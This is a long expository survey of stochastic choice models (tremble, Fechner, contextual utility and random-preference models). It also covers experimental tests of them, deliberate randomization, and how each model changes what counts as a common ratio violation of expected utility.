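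Wilcox tested contextual utility on Orme and Hey's data by estimating the model from some sets of prizes and predicting choices in another. This was hard because people took the safer gamble 76 percent of the time in the sets used for estimation but only 38 percent of the time in the set he predicted. Contextual utility predicted these choices significantly better than constant noise, strict utility or random preferences did. When he fitted all the choices at once, it was clearly better than strict utility but not clearly better than the other two.

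The guarantee that more cautious people choose the safer option more often covers pairs with three possible prizes. Apesteguia and Ballester found a counterexample with five ($0, $10, $50, $90 and $100). The safer gamble has a 90 percent chance of $50 and a 5 percent chance each of $0 and $100. The riskier one has a 10 percent chance each of $0 and $100 and a 40 percent chance each of $10 and $90. Contextual utility predicts that a more cautious person, with an r of 0.9, will choose the riskier gamble more often than someone with an r of 0.7. As r approaches 1, every prize above zero becomes almost equally good, so the gambles differ mainly in that the riskier one is 5 percentage points more likely to pay nothing.

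Contextual utility also explains only half of the East Anglia results. Against a sure sum, the £10 bets have a range of £0 to £10 and the long shot has a range of £0 to £40, so the long shot is noisier, as the students' choices suggested. But against a chance of £60, every pair has a range of £0 to £60, so the noise is the same for all the bets and the model can't produce the flatter curves for the £10 bets.

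Butler and colleagues found that a model by Blavatskyy could reproduce both halves. In this model, the person first finds the best lottery that both options are at least as good as, then compares how much each option adds to it. As in strict utility, the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total added. Suppose the options are a 25 percent chance of £40 and a 15 percent chance of £60, and that utility equals money. Both are at least as good as a 15 percent chance of £40, which is worth £6 on average. The 25 percent chance of £40 is worth £10 and so adds £4, while the 15 percent chance of £60 is worth £9 and adds £3. The person therefore chooses the 25 percent chance of £40 with probability 4/7, or 57 percent. A dominated option adds nothing, so the model predicts that nobody ever chooses it. Butler and colleagues only checked that the model could produce curves of the right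 shape, and did not fit it to the students' answers.

Other researchers make the noise depend directly on how hard the comparison is, some by using a measure of how different the options are. In decision field theory, by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, attention moves at random among the possible outcomes, so the noise depends on their utilities and probabilities. All these models replace s with a separate amount of noise for each pair, s(a,b), which lets them handle dominated options. A gamble that pays €20 or 5 cents is easy to compare with one that pays €20 or nothing, because they are identical except for the 5 cents. If s(a,b) were 0.0005 for that pair, the person would choose correctly more than 99 percent of the time and could still waver between €21 and the €50 gamble.

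When the noise varies between pairs, strong stochastic transitivity need not hold. In Wilcox's example, someone who maximizes average winnings faces three gambles worth 162, 160 and 150 on average. In contextual utility, the first beats the second by 2 out of a range of 300, and the second beats the third by 10 out of 300. But the first beats the third by 12 out of a range of 400, which is equivalent to only 9 out of 300. The person therefore chooses the first gamble over the third less often than the second over the third, despite having a consistent ranking. A violation may come from hard comparisons like these or from tastes that change between choices, and distinguishing the two requires further tests.

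Sung and Wincelberg point out that with no limits on s(a,b), the model would predict only that people choose the better option more than half the time. Some amount of noise would fit any rate above half. The model predicts more under the modest restriction that the noise between a and c is never greater than the noise between a and b plus the noise between b and c. Then, whenever P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, P(a,c) must be at least as large as the smaller of the two. Wilcox shows that contextual utility meets this restriction, except when every prize in one gamble is better than every prize in another.

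## Random-preference models: a new preference drawn for each choice

In tremble and Fechner models, people have one fixed preference and sometimes fail to act on it. In 1995 Loomes and Sugden proposed a third approach, in which people always act on their preference but the preference can change from one choice to the next. Each person has a set of possible preferences, all of which obey the core theory, and draws one at random for each choice, with a given probability for each preference. P(a,b) is then the total probability of the preferences that rank a above b. If the core theory is expected utility, the person always maximizes expected utility, but with a newly drawn utility function each time.

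### Drawing a level of risk aversion

Take the standard utility function from the last section, in which a higher r means more caution. Suppose a person draws r anew for each choice, with every value from 0 to 0.8 equally likely. Offered €20 for sure or an even chance of €50 or nothing, the person finds them equally good when

20¹⁻ʳ = 0.5 × 50¹⁻ʳ,

which gives an r of about 0.24. With any higher r, the person takes the €20. Values above 0.24 make up 70 percent of the range, so the person chooses the €20 70 percent of the time. Someone who answers this question twice, with a new draw each time, will switch on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of occasions.

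The same calculation gives a 47 percent chance of taking €15 over the gamble, 29 percent for €10 and 13 percent for €5. The person always takes a sure sum of €25 or more, because the gamble is worth only €25 to them even at the lowest possible r, which is 0. They never take a sure sum below €1.56, the gamble's value at an r of 0.8. As in a Fechner model, the choice probability rises gradually with the sure amount. But here it rises because the person's tastes vary, and on each occasion they know exactly which option is better.

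In a random-preference model, making a person more cautious by moving their whole range of r upwards never makes them more likely to choose a gamble over a sure sum. In the earlier choice between $5 for sure and a gamble on $1 or $60, a logit model made the gamble more popular among the most cautious people. In a random-preference model, a person takes that gamble only when they draw an r below about 0.19. This happens on just under a quarter of draws if the range is 0 to 0.8, and on about one in nine if the range is 0.1 to 0.9.

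The model doesn't specify the distribution of preferences, so a researcher has a lot of freedom in choosing one. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* combines random preferences with expected utility and shows that some distributions reproduce the usual pattern of preference reversals, but concludes that these distributions are hard to justify.

A group of people with fixed but different tastes can produce the same choice probabilities as one person with changing tastes. If 70 percent of people always take the €20 and 30 percent always take the gamble, the pooled share choosing the €20 is 70 percent, though nobody ever switches. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, notes that researchers usually have only pooled figures, because they can rarely ask each person about every pair many times. The results below on mixtures of preferences apply equally to groups and individuals,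 and telling the two apart requires asking the same person the same question repeatedly.

### Dominance and independence

A person whose possible preferences all respect dominance never chooses a dominated option. Loomes and Sugden did observe a few choices of dominated options, so researchers often add a small tremble to the model to account for them. Under expected utility, every draw respects dominance as long as utility always rises with money. For example, an even chance of €20 or 5 cents beats an even chance of €20 or nothing by half of u(0.05) − u(0), which may be tiny but is always positive.

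The independence axiom carries over to choice probabilities in a similar way. Suppose an experimenter mixes lotteries a and b with a third lottery c, so that the person faces a or b with probability k and c otherwise. Writing EU for expected utility, the difference between the two mixtures is

[k EU(a) + (1 − k) EU(c)] − [k EU(b) + (1 − k) EU(c)] = k (EU(a) − EU(b)).

Multiplying the difference in expected utility between a and b by a positive k doesn't change its sign, so every draw that favored a over b still favors the mixture containing a, and the choice probability stays the same. Under this model, someone who takes €20 over an even chance of €50 on 70 percent of occasions must also take a 10 percent chance of €20 over a 5 percent chance of €50 on 70 percent of occasions. Gul and Pesendorfer call this property linearity in *Random Expected Utility* (2006), and it is central to the dispute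 over the common ratio effect.

Expected utility with Fechner noise satisfies only part of this condition. Replacing c with a different lottery doesn't change the choice probability, but lowering k moves it towards 50 percent.

Gul and Pesendorfer also identified exactly which choice probabilities random expected utility can produce, including for choices among more than two lotteries. The probabilities must meet four conditions, which include linearity and a technical continuity requirement. A third condition is that adding lotteries to a set can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because any draw that ranks a lottery first in the larger set also ranks it first in the smaller one.

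The remaining condition rules out choosing a mixture of lotteries when those lotteries are also available. Suppose the options are €20 for sure, an even chance of €50, and a coin toss to decide between those two. For any utility function, the coin toss has an expected utility halfway between the other two, so it is never the best option unless all three tie. A logit model instead predicts that someone who values the gamble at exactly €20 will pick each option a third of the time, because all three have the same value. Many of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects varied their answers on purpose to hedge. This is hard to reconcile with random expected utility, because someone who strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to either one isn't maximizing expected utility on that occasion.

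### Noise in the prizes or in the lotteries

Random expected utility can also be written as a model with noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid do this by giving each prize x a utility of u(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is random. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a lottery that pays x with probability p is worth

p(u(x) + ε(x)).

In a Fechner model with independent noise, the noise belongs to the lottery as a whole, which is worth

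pu(x) + ε.

Cutting p to a tenth shrinks the noise along with the value in the first formula, but only the value in the second.

Noise in the prizes must be limited, because if ε(20) is high enough and ε(50) low enough, the person will prefer €20 to €50 on that occasion. Random expected utility respects dominance only if every utility function the person might draw increases with money, although Echenique and Tserenjigmid write that it always respects dominance.

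Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question adding independent noise to each lottery's value as a way to make expected utility random, because the person then practically never has an expected utility preference. An expected utility maximizer must value a coin toss between two lotteries at exactly the midpoint of their values. If the coin toss and the two lotteries each have separate continuous noise, the probability that the coin toss's value equals that midpoint is zero.

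The strength of the objection depends on what the noise represents. If it is a change in taste, a model in which no taste obeys expected utility is a strange version of the theory. But if it is a misjudgment, the person's real values are V(a) and V(b), which do obey the theory, and there is no reason to expect misjudgments to obey the independence axiom. Orme and Hey used noise in this second sense. The two interpretations also differ on whether a person who takes the gamble on Monday and the €20 on Tuesday has made a mistake, since both choices may have been right if tastes change.

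### Mixtures of rankings

When people choose between options with no stated probabilities, such as job offers or snacks, the core theory may require only transitivity. Each preference is then a ranking of the options from best to worst, and the random-preference model is a mixture of all possible rankings, with weights that add up to 1. Three options have six possible rankings, and ten options have more than 3.6 million.

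Although the weights can take any values, the choice probabilities can't. For any three options,

P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. To derive it, take a single ranking and replace each probability with 1 if the ranking puts the first option above the second and 0 if not. The left side could exceed 1 only if the ranking put a above b and b above c, but not a above c, which transitivity forbids. Every ranking therefore satisfies the inequality, and so does any weighted average of rankings.

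The inequality also applies with the letters in any other order. Since P(c,a) is 1 − P(a,c), all the versions for three options amount to one statement:

1 ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2.

Every ranking of a, b and c satisfies either one or two of the three claims "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a".

Si gives two cases that separate changing tastes from hard comparisons. In one, P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both 0.9 and P(a,c) is 0.6. No mixture of rankings can produce these numbers, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. Only 10 percent of draws put b above a, and 10 percent put c above b. At least 80 percent must therefore rank a first, b second and c third, so P(a,c) has to be at least 0.8.

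A person with a fixed ranking could still choose this way if a and c were especially hard to compare, but the noise would have to vary a great deal between pairs. Under the modest restriction described at the end of the last section, P(a,c) must be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities, which is 0.9 here. These probabilities are therefore evidence against both random preferences and the more restrictive models of noise.

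In the other case, P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both 2/3 and P(a,c) is 1/3. The person usually chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are at least 1/2, so is P(a,c). No fixed ranking can explain these choices if the person picks the higher-ranked option in each pair more than half the time, even if the noise varies between pairs. But the triangle inequality holds, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1.

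Suppose someone is choosing between three job offers. Job a pays the most, followed by b and then c. Job b is the closest to home, followed by c and then a. Job c is the most interesting, followed by a and then b. If the person is equally likely to decide by pay, distance or interest each time, they will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability two-thirds. These majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that the same thing can happen in an election with three equal groups of voters.

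Individual answers form cycles too, because the person makes a new draw for each question. The chance of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a is (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the chance of the opposite cycle is (1/3)³, or 1/27. The total is one third, more than the 25 percent expected from someone who flips a coin for every answer. If the person drew one ranking and kept it for all three questions, the answers would never form a cycle.

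In any mixture of transitive rankings, P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(c,a) add up to at most 2, so if all three are equal, none can exceed 2/3. An experimenter who found 75 percent for all three, with enough answers to rule out chance, would have to reject every such mixture.

With up to five options, pairwise choice probabilities that satisfy every triangle inequality always fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more, they may not, because each inequality involves only three options, while a ranking orders all of them. For example, with options a, b, c, x, y and z, suppose a beats x half the time but never beats y or z, b beats y half the time but never x or z, and c beats z half the time but never x or y. Every pair within a, b and c splits evenly, as does every pair within x, y and z. These probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality for all 20 sets of three options, but no mixture of rankings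 produces them.

Yet no mixture of rankings fits. If one ranking put a above x and b above y, it would also have to put x above b and y above a, since b never beats x and a never beats y. That makes a cycle (a above x, x above b, b above y, y above a), which no ranking can contain. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so any ranking can include at most one of "a beats x", "b beats y" and "c beats z". Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 1, but in the example they add up to 1.5. For larger sets, researchers need extra inequalities to rule out such cases, or a computer search for weights that fit.

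### Independent noise also produces a mixture of rankings

The term "random utility" covers any model in which utilities are random, including both random-preference models and models that add independent noise to each option. Echenique and Tserenjigmid use the term this way, following Strzalecki's *Random Utility* (2025). With a finite number of options, any random utility model can be written as fixed values plus noise, as long as the noise may be correlated across options. In the risk-aversion example, the noise is strongly correlated because a low r makes all risky gambles more attractive.

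Independent noise on each option also produces a mixture of rankings. Adding a separate draw of noise to each option's value ranks the options, and each ranking's weight is the probability that the noise produces it. In the logit model, if a, b and c have strict utilities of 4, 2 and 1, a comes first with probability 4/7, and b then comes ahead of c with probability 2/3. The ranking a, b, c therefore has a weight of 8/21, or about 38 percent.

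The table compares these weights with two other mixtures, one from the job example and one from a snack-choice experiment by John Clithero. In the snack mixture, a is a KitKat, b is M&M's and c is Fruit Snacks. Si found a set of rankings that reproduces the percentages observed in the pooled snack choices.

| | Logit | Snacks | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a, b, c | 38% | 58% | 33% |
| Weight of a, c, b | 19% | 3% | 0% |
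| Weight of b, a, c | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Weight of b, c, a | 6% | 0% | 33% |
| Weight of c, a, b | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| Weight of c, b, a | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| P(a,b) | 67% | 84% | 67% |
| P(b,c) | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| P(a,c) | 80% | 61% | 33% |

Only the logit mixture satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which holds whenever the noise is independent and has the same distribution for each option. In the snack data, the condition requires P(a,c) to be at least 84 percent, the larger of the other two figures, but P(a,c) is only 61 percent. Chocolate and fruit snacks may be hard to compare. Or some people may nearly always want chocolate and others want fruit, while most people in both groups rank the KitKat above the M&M's. Both explanations fit these three numbers, but Si found that differences in taste explained the full snack data better than difficulty of comparison did.

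A mixture of rankings can also reproduce trembles. Someone with one ranking and a 15 percent error rate has the same choice probabilities as someone who follows that ranking on 85 percent of draws and its exact reverse on the other 15 percent. So when the options are plain items to rank, the random-preference model is the least restrictive of the three, because it can reproduce every pattern that trembles or independent noise can, as well as others.

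The triangle inequalities are a loose constraint. If P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(a,c) are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity a quarter of the time, the triangle inequalities two-thirds of the time, and weak stochastic transitivity three-quarters of the time. A mixture of rankings that fits choices among three options has therefore passed a fairly easy test, which matters when researchers fit such mixtures to language models.

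The random-preference model becomes stricter when every drawn preference must satisfy a theory such as expected utility, and its predictions then differ from those of independent noise. Under independent noise, an agent can choose a dominated lottery, and choice probabilities can change when an experimenter mixes both options with a third lottery. Random expected utility with increasing utility functions rules out both, but it allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

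The person who draws r between 0 and 0.8 violates strong stochastic transitivity when choosing among three options. Let a be an even chance of €51 or nothing, b an even chance of €50 or nothing, and c €15 for sure. The person always chooses a over b, because a dominates it, and chooses b over c 53 percent of the time. The extra euro makes little difference to the comparison with €15, so the person chooses a over c only 54 percent of the time, not the required 100 percent. Always choosing a over b would mean in a Fechner model that a is much better, but in a random-preference model it means only that a is better under every draw, perhaps by very little.

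The core theory can also rule out the cyclic majorities of the job example. It does so when only r varies and each pair of options changes order at most once as r rises. If the median draw ranks a above b, then so do all the draws on one side of it, which make up at least half. The majorities therefore follow the median draw's ranking and can't form a cycle. Expected utility alone doesn't rule out a cycle among the three jobs, because it doesn't restrict how a person ranks prizes that aren't amounts of money.

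## Which model fits human choices best

Experimenters compare the three models by asking questions on which the models disagree. With expected utility as the core theory, the predictions are:

| | Tremble | Fechner | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | Equally many switches on every pair | More switches when the options are close in value | More switches when the possible preferences disagree |
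| One option dominates | Errors as common as on any other pair | Errors common if the difference in value is small | No errors |
| Both chances of winning cut to a quarter | Choice probability stays the same | Choice probability moves towards 50% | Choice probability stays the same |

Of the three models, the tremble model fits repeated choices worst. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people a bet with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a larger amount, and repeated each version 14 times. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice*, reproduce one person's record. He never took the bet when the prize was 7 cents, always took it at 16 cents, and took it more and more often in between. The tremble model has a fixed error rate, so under it the share of bets he took would have jumped at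 a single amount. The gradual rise fits both of the other models, so repeated questions alone can't distinguish between them.

Scaling down the chances of winning can distinguish a Fechner model from a random-preference model. The person in the Fechner example chooses €30 for sure over an even chance of €50 86 percent of the time, and €15 for sure 27 percent of the time. Cutting both options' chances of winning to a quarter of their original values, 25 percent and 12.5 percent, also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. The Fechner model then predicts 61 percent for the €30 option and 44 percent for the €15 option. Both figures move toward 50 percent because the curve flattens around €20, the amount at which the person is indifferent. In a random-preference model, neither figure changes.

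Loomes and Pogrebna designed an experiment to trace such curves. People chose between an 80 percent chance of £40 and 11 sure sums from £16 to £36, and then between a 20 percent chance of £40 and a 25 percent chance of each of the same sums. They made every choice four times. An experimenter who tested only one of the higher sums could mistake the flattening for a violation of independence, but under Fechner noise the shift must go the other way at the lower sums. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that, for most people, no noise term added to a core theory that includes the independence axiom can explain their departures from it. Four answers per choice give only a rough curve for each person, but Loomes and Pogrebna estimated that a precise one would take 600 to 800 questions, which they thought too tedious to produce good data.

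### Testing all three models on the same people

Loomes and Sugden compared the three models in their 1998 experiment with 92 people. The tremble model generally did poorly. The Fechner model predicted more choices of dominated options than people made, and the random-preference model couldn't account for the few they did make.

The hard pairs imply an error rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, people would have chosen the dominated option about 94 times in 920 choices, but they chose it 13 times. Loomes and Sugden also found patterns that none of the three models could produce with expected utility as the core theory.

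Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, therefore let the core theory vary as well. They analyzed the choices of two groups of 46 people who each faced 90 problems, and combined the models of noise with either expected utility or rank-dependent utility. In rank-dependent utility theory, people distort probabilities. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a chance p of winning x is worth

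w(p)u(x),

where w is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When a lottery has several prizes, the weight on each one also depends on its rank among them, which keeps the theory consistent with dominance. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) equals p.

Someone with such a curve can violate independence without any noise. Suppose €20 has a utility of 0.5 and €50 a utility of 1, and that w(0.5) is 0.4, w(0.1) is 0.15 and w(0.05) is 0.1. This person prefers €20 for sure, worth 0.5, to a 50 percent chance of €50, worth 0.4. But they prefer a 5 percent chance of €50, worth 0.1, to a 10 percent chance of €20, worth 0.075.

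Rank-dependent utility combined with random preferences and a tremble fit best. Adding a tremble helps the random preference model account for dominated choices, but it doesn't help the basic Fechner model, which already predicts too many of them. As people gained experience, they trembled less and their choices came closer to expected utility. Some of the departures from expected utility therefore probably came from unfamiliarity, and a short experiment would overstate them.

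The second result comes from the same 92 people as the first, so it is not an independent replication. The Fechner model that lost was the basic version, which assumes the same amount of noise for every pair of options. Later versions let the noise vary between pairs, and one of them, Wilcox's contextual utility, predicted choices in Orme and Hey's data better than random preferences did.

### Allowing for differences between people

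Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six assumptions about choice probabilities that researchers had relied on. They used data on the common ratio effect, the tendency to choose a safer option less often when both chances of winning are cut by the same factor. Two of the assumptions held up, one for data pooled across people and one for individuals. But the pooled model is only informative if the researcher also restricts how people may differ, and every restriction they tried failed. The versions of the individual model that were simple enough to estimate also failed.

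Such restrictions matter because, under Fechner noise with expected utility, cutting both chances of winning by the same proportion can flip a group's majority choice even though it can't flip any one person's usual choice. Suppose 60 percent of people moderately prefer the safer option and choose it 90 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent strongly prefer the riskier option and choose the safer one only 1 percent of the time. Overall, the safer option gets 54 percent of the choices. If both chances of winning fall to a quarter of their original values, a logit model predicts that the first group will choose the safer option 63 percent of the time and the second group 24 percent. Its overall share drops to 48 percent, although nobody's preference has changed.

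A researcher who assumed that everyone was alike would take that flip as proof against expected utility. The 1998 experiment avoided part of this problem by asking each person every question twice, and the 2002 analysis allowed for differences by treating each person as a draw from a population. Such an analysis still has to assume a shape for the population's distribution.

### Predicting choices in new situations

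*Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008) compared five models of noise, combining them with core theories such as expected utility and rank-dependent utility. It found that the model of noise may matter far more than the core theory for predicting choices.

Suppose someone chooses an even chance of €24 over a sure €10 70 percent of the time, and a researcher wants to predict the same choice with all the prizes tripled. A logit model in which utility equals money predicts 93 percent, because the difference in value triples while the noise stays the same. A tremble model and a strict utility model both predict 70 percent. So does a random-preference model in which only risk aversion varies, if it uses the standard utility function, because tripling the prizes doesn't change which option each drawn preference favors. Replacing expected utility with rank-dependent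 utility, while keeping utility equal to money, would change none of these predictions.

Wilcox limits the claim to prediction. A researcher who wants to know whether people distort probabilities still needs the correct core theory, and two theories that predict equally well may explain the choices differently.

### Evidence since 2020

Recent studies have mostly tested parts of the ranking, without comparing all the models again. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between 37 pairs of lotteries, each shown four times in a shuffled order. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, so that the utilities did not depend on the answers they were trying to explain. Only three students were fully consistent. The closer the options in a pair were in expected utility, the more often students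 varied their answers, with a correlation of about 0.7 across the pairs.

That result is evidence against a fixed error rate, but it doesn't favor Fechner noise over random preferences, since both predict more switching near indifference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues got similar results using either model to estimate the utilities.

One of the 37 pairs, which had a dominated option, separates the models more clearly. Its options differed very little in expected utility, by an amount comparable to that in four hard pairs on which students varied their answers about half the time. Under constant Fechner noise, or a tremble with the error rate of the hard pairs, about 50 of the 103 students should have varied their answers on the dominated pair, but only four did. A random preference model with the 2.8 percent tremble implied by the 1998 data predicts five or six. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count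 this as evidence for models in which a preference parameter varies and against models that add noise to each option's utility. However, the result comes from a single pair, and a Fechner model with less noise on easy comparisons could also produce it.

For ordinary pairs, the choice of model may matter less. Keffert and Schweizer estimated risk aversion for each person in the Danish data. They got fairly similar results from a random-preference model and from their own model, which adds noise to the amount of money needed to make one gamble as good as the other. All the gambles had at most two prizes, and Keffert and Schweizer expect the results to differ more with more complicated gambles. They see little reason for any one model to fit best consistently, because people make different mistakes in different situations.

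Keffert and Schweizer also describe a test that could separate the two kinds of model, which they leave for others to run. It uses two gambles with the same worst prize, equally likely in both, but the first gamble has less risk among its better prizes. An extremely cautious person slightly prefers the first. If the second gamble's worst prize increases by one cent, someone cautious enough will prefer the second, because they care almost only about the worst outcome. If preferences are random but always extremely cautious, the person should switch from nearly always choosing the first gamble to nearly always choosing the second. If the noise applies to money values, the person should choose each gamble about half the time, both before and after the cent is added.

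The broad pattern has held since 1998 where researchers have tested it. Models with a constant error rate fit badly, and models with constant Fechner noise have trouble with dominated options. It is still unclear whether random-preference models also fit better than the newer Fechner models. Economists still use Fechner models the most, as Sung and Wincelberg note, and the logit and probit versions are the most popular.

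### People who randomize on purpose

None of the three models covers people who vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found that most of their 80 subjects did this when asked the same question three times in a row. Subjects could also pay a small fee to have a coin toss decide for them, and about 29 percent did so at least once.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva developed a theory of this behavior in *Deliberately Stochastic*. The chooser has a fixed preference over lotteries, including mixtures of the available options, and varies their choices to achieve the best mixture. Suppose someone prefers c to a and c to b, but likes a coin toss between a and b best of all. Offered only a and c, they may always take c. If b is added, they take a and b half the time each, so the chance of choosing a rises from zero to 50 percent. Under random preferences, adding an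 option can never raise the chance of choosing an existing one.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize but doubt that this explains much of the usual inconsistency. Agranov and Ortoleva sorted their questions into easy and hard, and argued that differences in expected utility did little beyond that to predict which ones people answered inconsistently. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the sorting already captured those differences. The two options differed in average payoff by $15 to $60 in the easy questions and by at most $7.25 in the hard ones, with nothing in between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues filled the gap with 30 intermediate questions in their own experiment, and students varied their answers on about 16 percent of these, compared with 50 percent of the hard questions and 1.5 percent of the easy ones.

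They then tested directly whether people's inconsistent answers matched the mixtures they wanted. After making their repeated choices, the Zurich students saw each pair again and picked one of five urns, which gave them the first lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Someone who had been mixing on purpose could pick the urn that matched their earlier answers. Students chose a genuine mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of all cases, and it matched their earlier answers in only 15 percent of those 945.

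An exact match is a demanding standard, because a student who wanted a 50 percent mixture and privately tossed a coin each time would choose each lottery exactly twice in only 37.5 percent of cases. But the full results also show a mismatch between the urns students picked and their repeated answers. Students picked the 50 percent urn in 337 cases, and in 54 percent of these they had given the same answer all four times, which coin tosses would give only 12.5 percent of the time. In about half of the cases where students had varied their answers, they picked an urn with no mixing.

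Two further experiments with online participants suggest that few people want a coin to decide for them. In one, 225 people could choose a lottery themselves or let a free coin toss decide, and they chose the coin about 5 percent of the time. Halving all the prizes, which brings the options closer in value, raised the rate only from 4.7 to 5.5 percent. In the other, 221 people took the coin 12 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Three-quarters of them never paid for it. Yet when no coin was offered, the same people varied their answers on 32 percent of the pairs.

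Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, reach the opposite conclusion from a replication with 109 students in Rome. The students saw each pair four times in a shuffled order and then three times in a row. The share of cases in which a student's answers varied fell from 34 percent in the shuffled part to 20 percent in the consecutive part for easy pairs, and from 38 to 27 percent for hard pairs. Because students could see that the consecutive questions were the same, Manghi and colleagues regard most of the remaining variation as deliberate. They attribute it to attention shifting between features such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize.

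Part of the fall comes from the design, because three answers have fewer chances to differ than four. If each student had kept the same choice probabilities and answered independently each time, the rates would still have dropped to between 27 and 29 percent on easy pairs and between 30 and 33 percent on hard ones. Making the repeats obvious therefore reduced the variation less than the raw figures suggest, especially on hard pairs. This fits both deliberate mixing and noise that is new each time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a random utility model allows inconsistent answers to consecutive questions as long as the chooser gets a fresh draw for each one. Someone who reconsiders the same two lotteries may come to a different view.

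Asking people about their reasons gives mixed results. In Rome, 72.5 percent of students said they had used a strategy, though not necessarily mixing. Of the 221 people in the online experiment, about 90 percent noticed that questions were repeated, and most of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they hadn't tried, ten described hedging or something like it, and 12 said they had changed their minds. That experiment shuffled its repeated questions, as most experiments do. Deliberate mixing therefore probably explains a larger share of the variation when the same question is asked several times in a row than in the shuffled data researchers normally use to compare the three models.

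## When the common ratio effect shows a violation of expected utility

The economist Maurice Allais introduced the common ratio effect in 1953 with a choice between 100 million francs for sure and a 98 percent chance of 500 million. A person might well take the sure sum, yet prefer a 0.98 percent chance of 500 million to a 1 percent chance of 100 million. In the best-known version, from 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Eighty percent of the participants took the sure sum. When they divided both chances of winning by four, only 35 percent of participants preferred a 25 percent chance of $3,000 to a 20 percent chance of $4,000.

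### One person's choices under four specifications

Suppose one person answers these two questions many times and takes the $3,000 on 80 percent of occasions. If this person maximizes expected utility, how often will they choose the 25 percent chance of $3,000 in the second pair?

In a tremble model, the person prefers the safer option in both pairs and errs 20 percent of the time, so they choose it 80 percent of the time in both. The share is also 80 percent in both pairs in a random-preference model, because expected utility is linear in probabilities, so each utility function the person might draw ranks the options the same way in both pairs. In a strict utility model, 4 to 1 odds of choosing the safer option mean that it has four times the expected utility of the riskier one. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, cutting both chances of winning to a quarter does the same to both expected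 utilities, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

In a logit Fechner model, by contrast, the log odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility, so cutting that difference to a quarter replaces the odds with their fourth root. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 1.41 to 1, which is a choice probability of 59 percent.

| Specification | Predicted after the cut | If the person chooses 59% | If 80% | If 30% |
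|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble | 80% | Violation | Consistent | Violation |
| Random preference | 80% | Violation | Consistent | Violation |
| Strict utility | 80% | Violation | Consistent | Violation |
| Logit Fechner | 59% | Consistent | Violation | Violation |

A fall to 59 percent is therefore what expected utility predicts under one specification and evidence against it under the other three. A constant 80 percent counts against expected utility under the logit model, even though it looks perfectly consistent with the theory. Only the fall to 30 percent is evidence against expected utility under all four specifications.

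The newer Fechner models also differ in their predictions. Wilcox's contextual utility also predicts 59 percent, because the best and worst prizes, and therefore the noise, are the same in both pairs. In Blavatskyy's model, the amount that each option adds falls to a quarter of its original size, and the prediction stays at 80 percent.

The strict utility prediction depends on the utility of winning nothing, which expected utility theory leaves open. The theory allows adding a constant to every utility, but doing so changes the ratio between the options' expected utilities. If the two options have expected utilities of 4 and 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0.5, cutting the chances of winning to a quarter brings the expected utilities to 1.375 and 0.625, and the predicted rate falls from 80 to 69 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove a more general result. If choice probabilities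 depend only on the two expected utilities, they can stay the same after a cut in the chances of winning only if they depend on the ratio. Even then, they change when the experimenter mixes both options with something other than nothing.

### What a group of noisy people can produce

Most experimenters ask each person each question once, so their percentages describe groups, which makes the fall to 30 percent less conclusive. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) worked out which percentages a group could produce if everyone obeys expected utility and picks their preferred option at least half the time.

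A fall from 80 to 30 percent in the share choosing the safer option is just possible under expected utility with random errors. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the safer option in both pairs, never err in the first pair and choose at random in the second. The other 40 percent prefer the riskier option in both pairs, choose at random in the first and never err in the second. The safer option then gets 60 + 20 = 80 percent of choices in the first pair and 30 + 0 = 30 percent in the second.

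This group is a strange one, since the cut makes the choice harder for some people and easier for others. McGranaghan and colleagues also give the limit for groups in which the second pair is at least as hard for everyone, as it is under constant Fechner noise. The safer option's share can then fall by no more than half, from 80 to 40 percent. The logit model is stricter still. However much people differ in their tastes and noise levels, a cut to a quarter can't bring 80 percent below about 56. (The lowest figure comes from a group in which 88 percent of people choose the safer option 91 percent of the time and the rest never do.)

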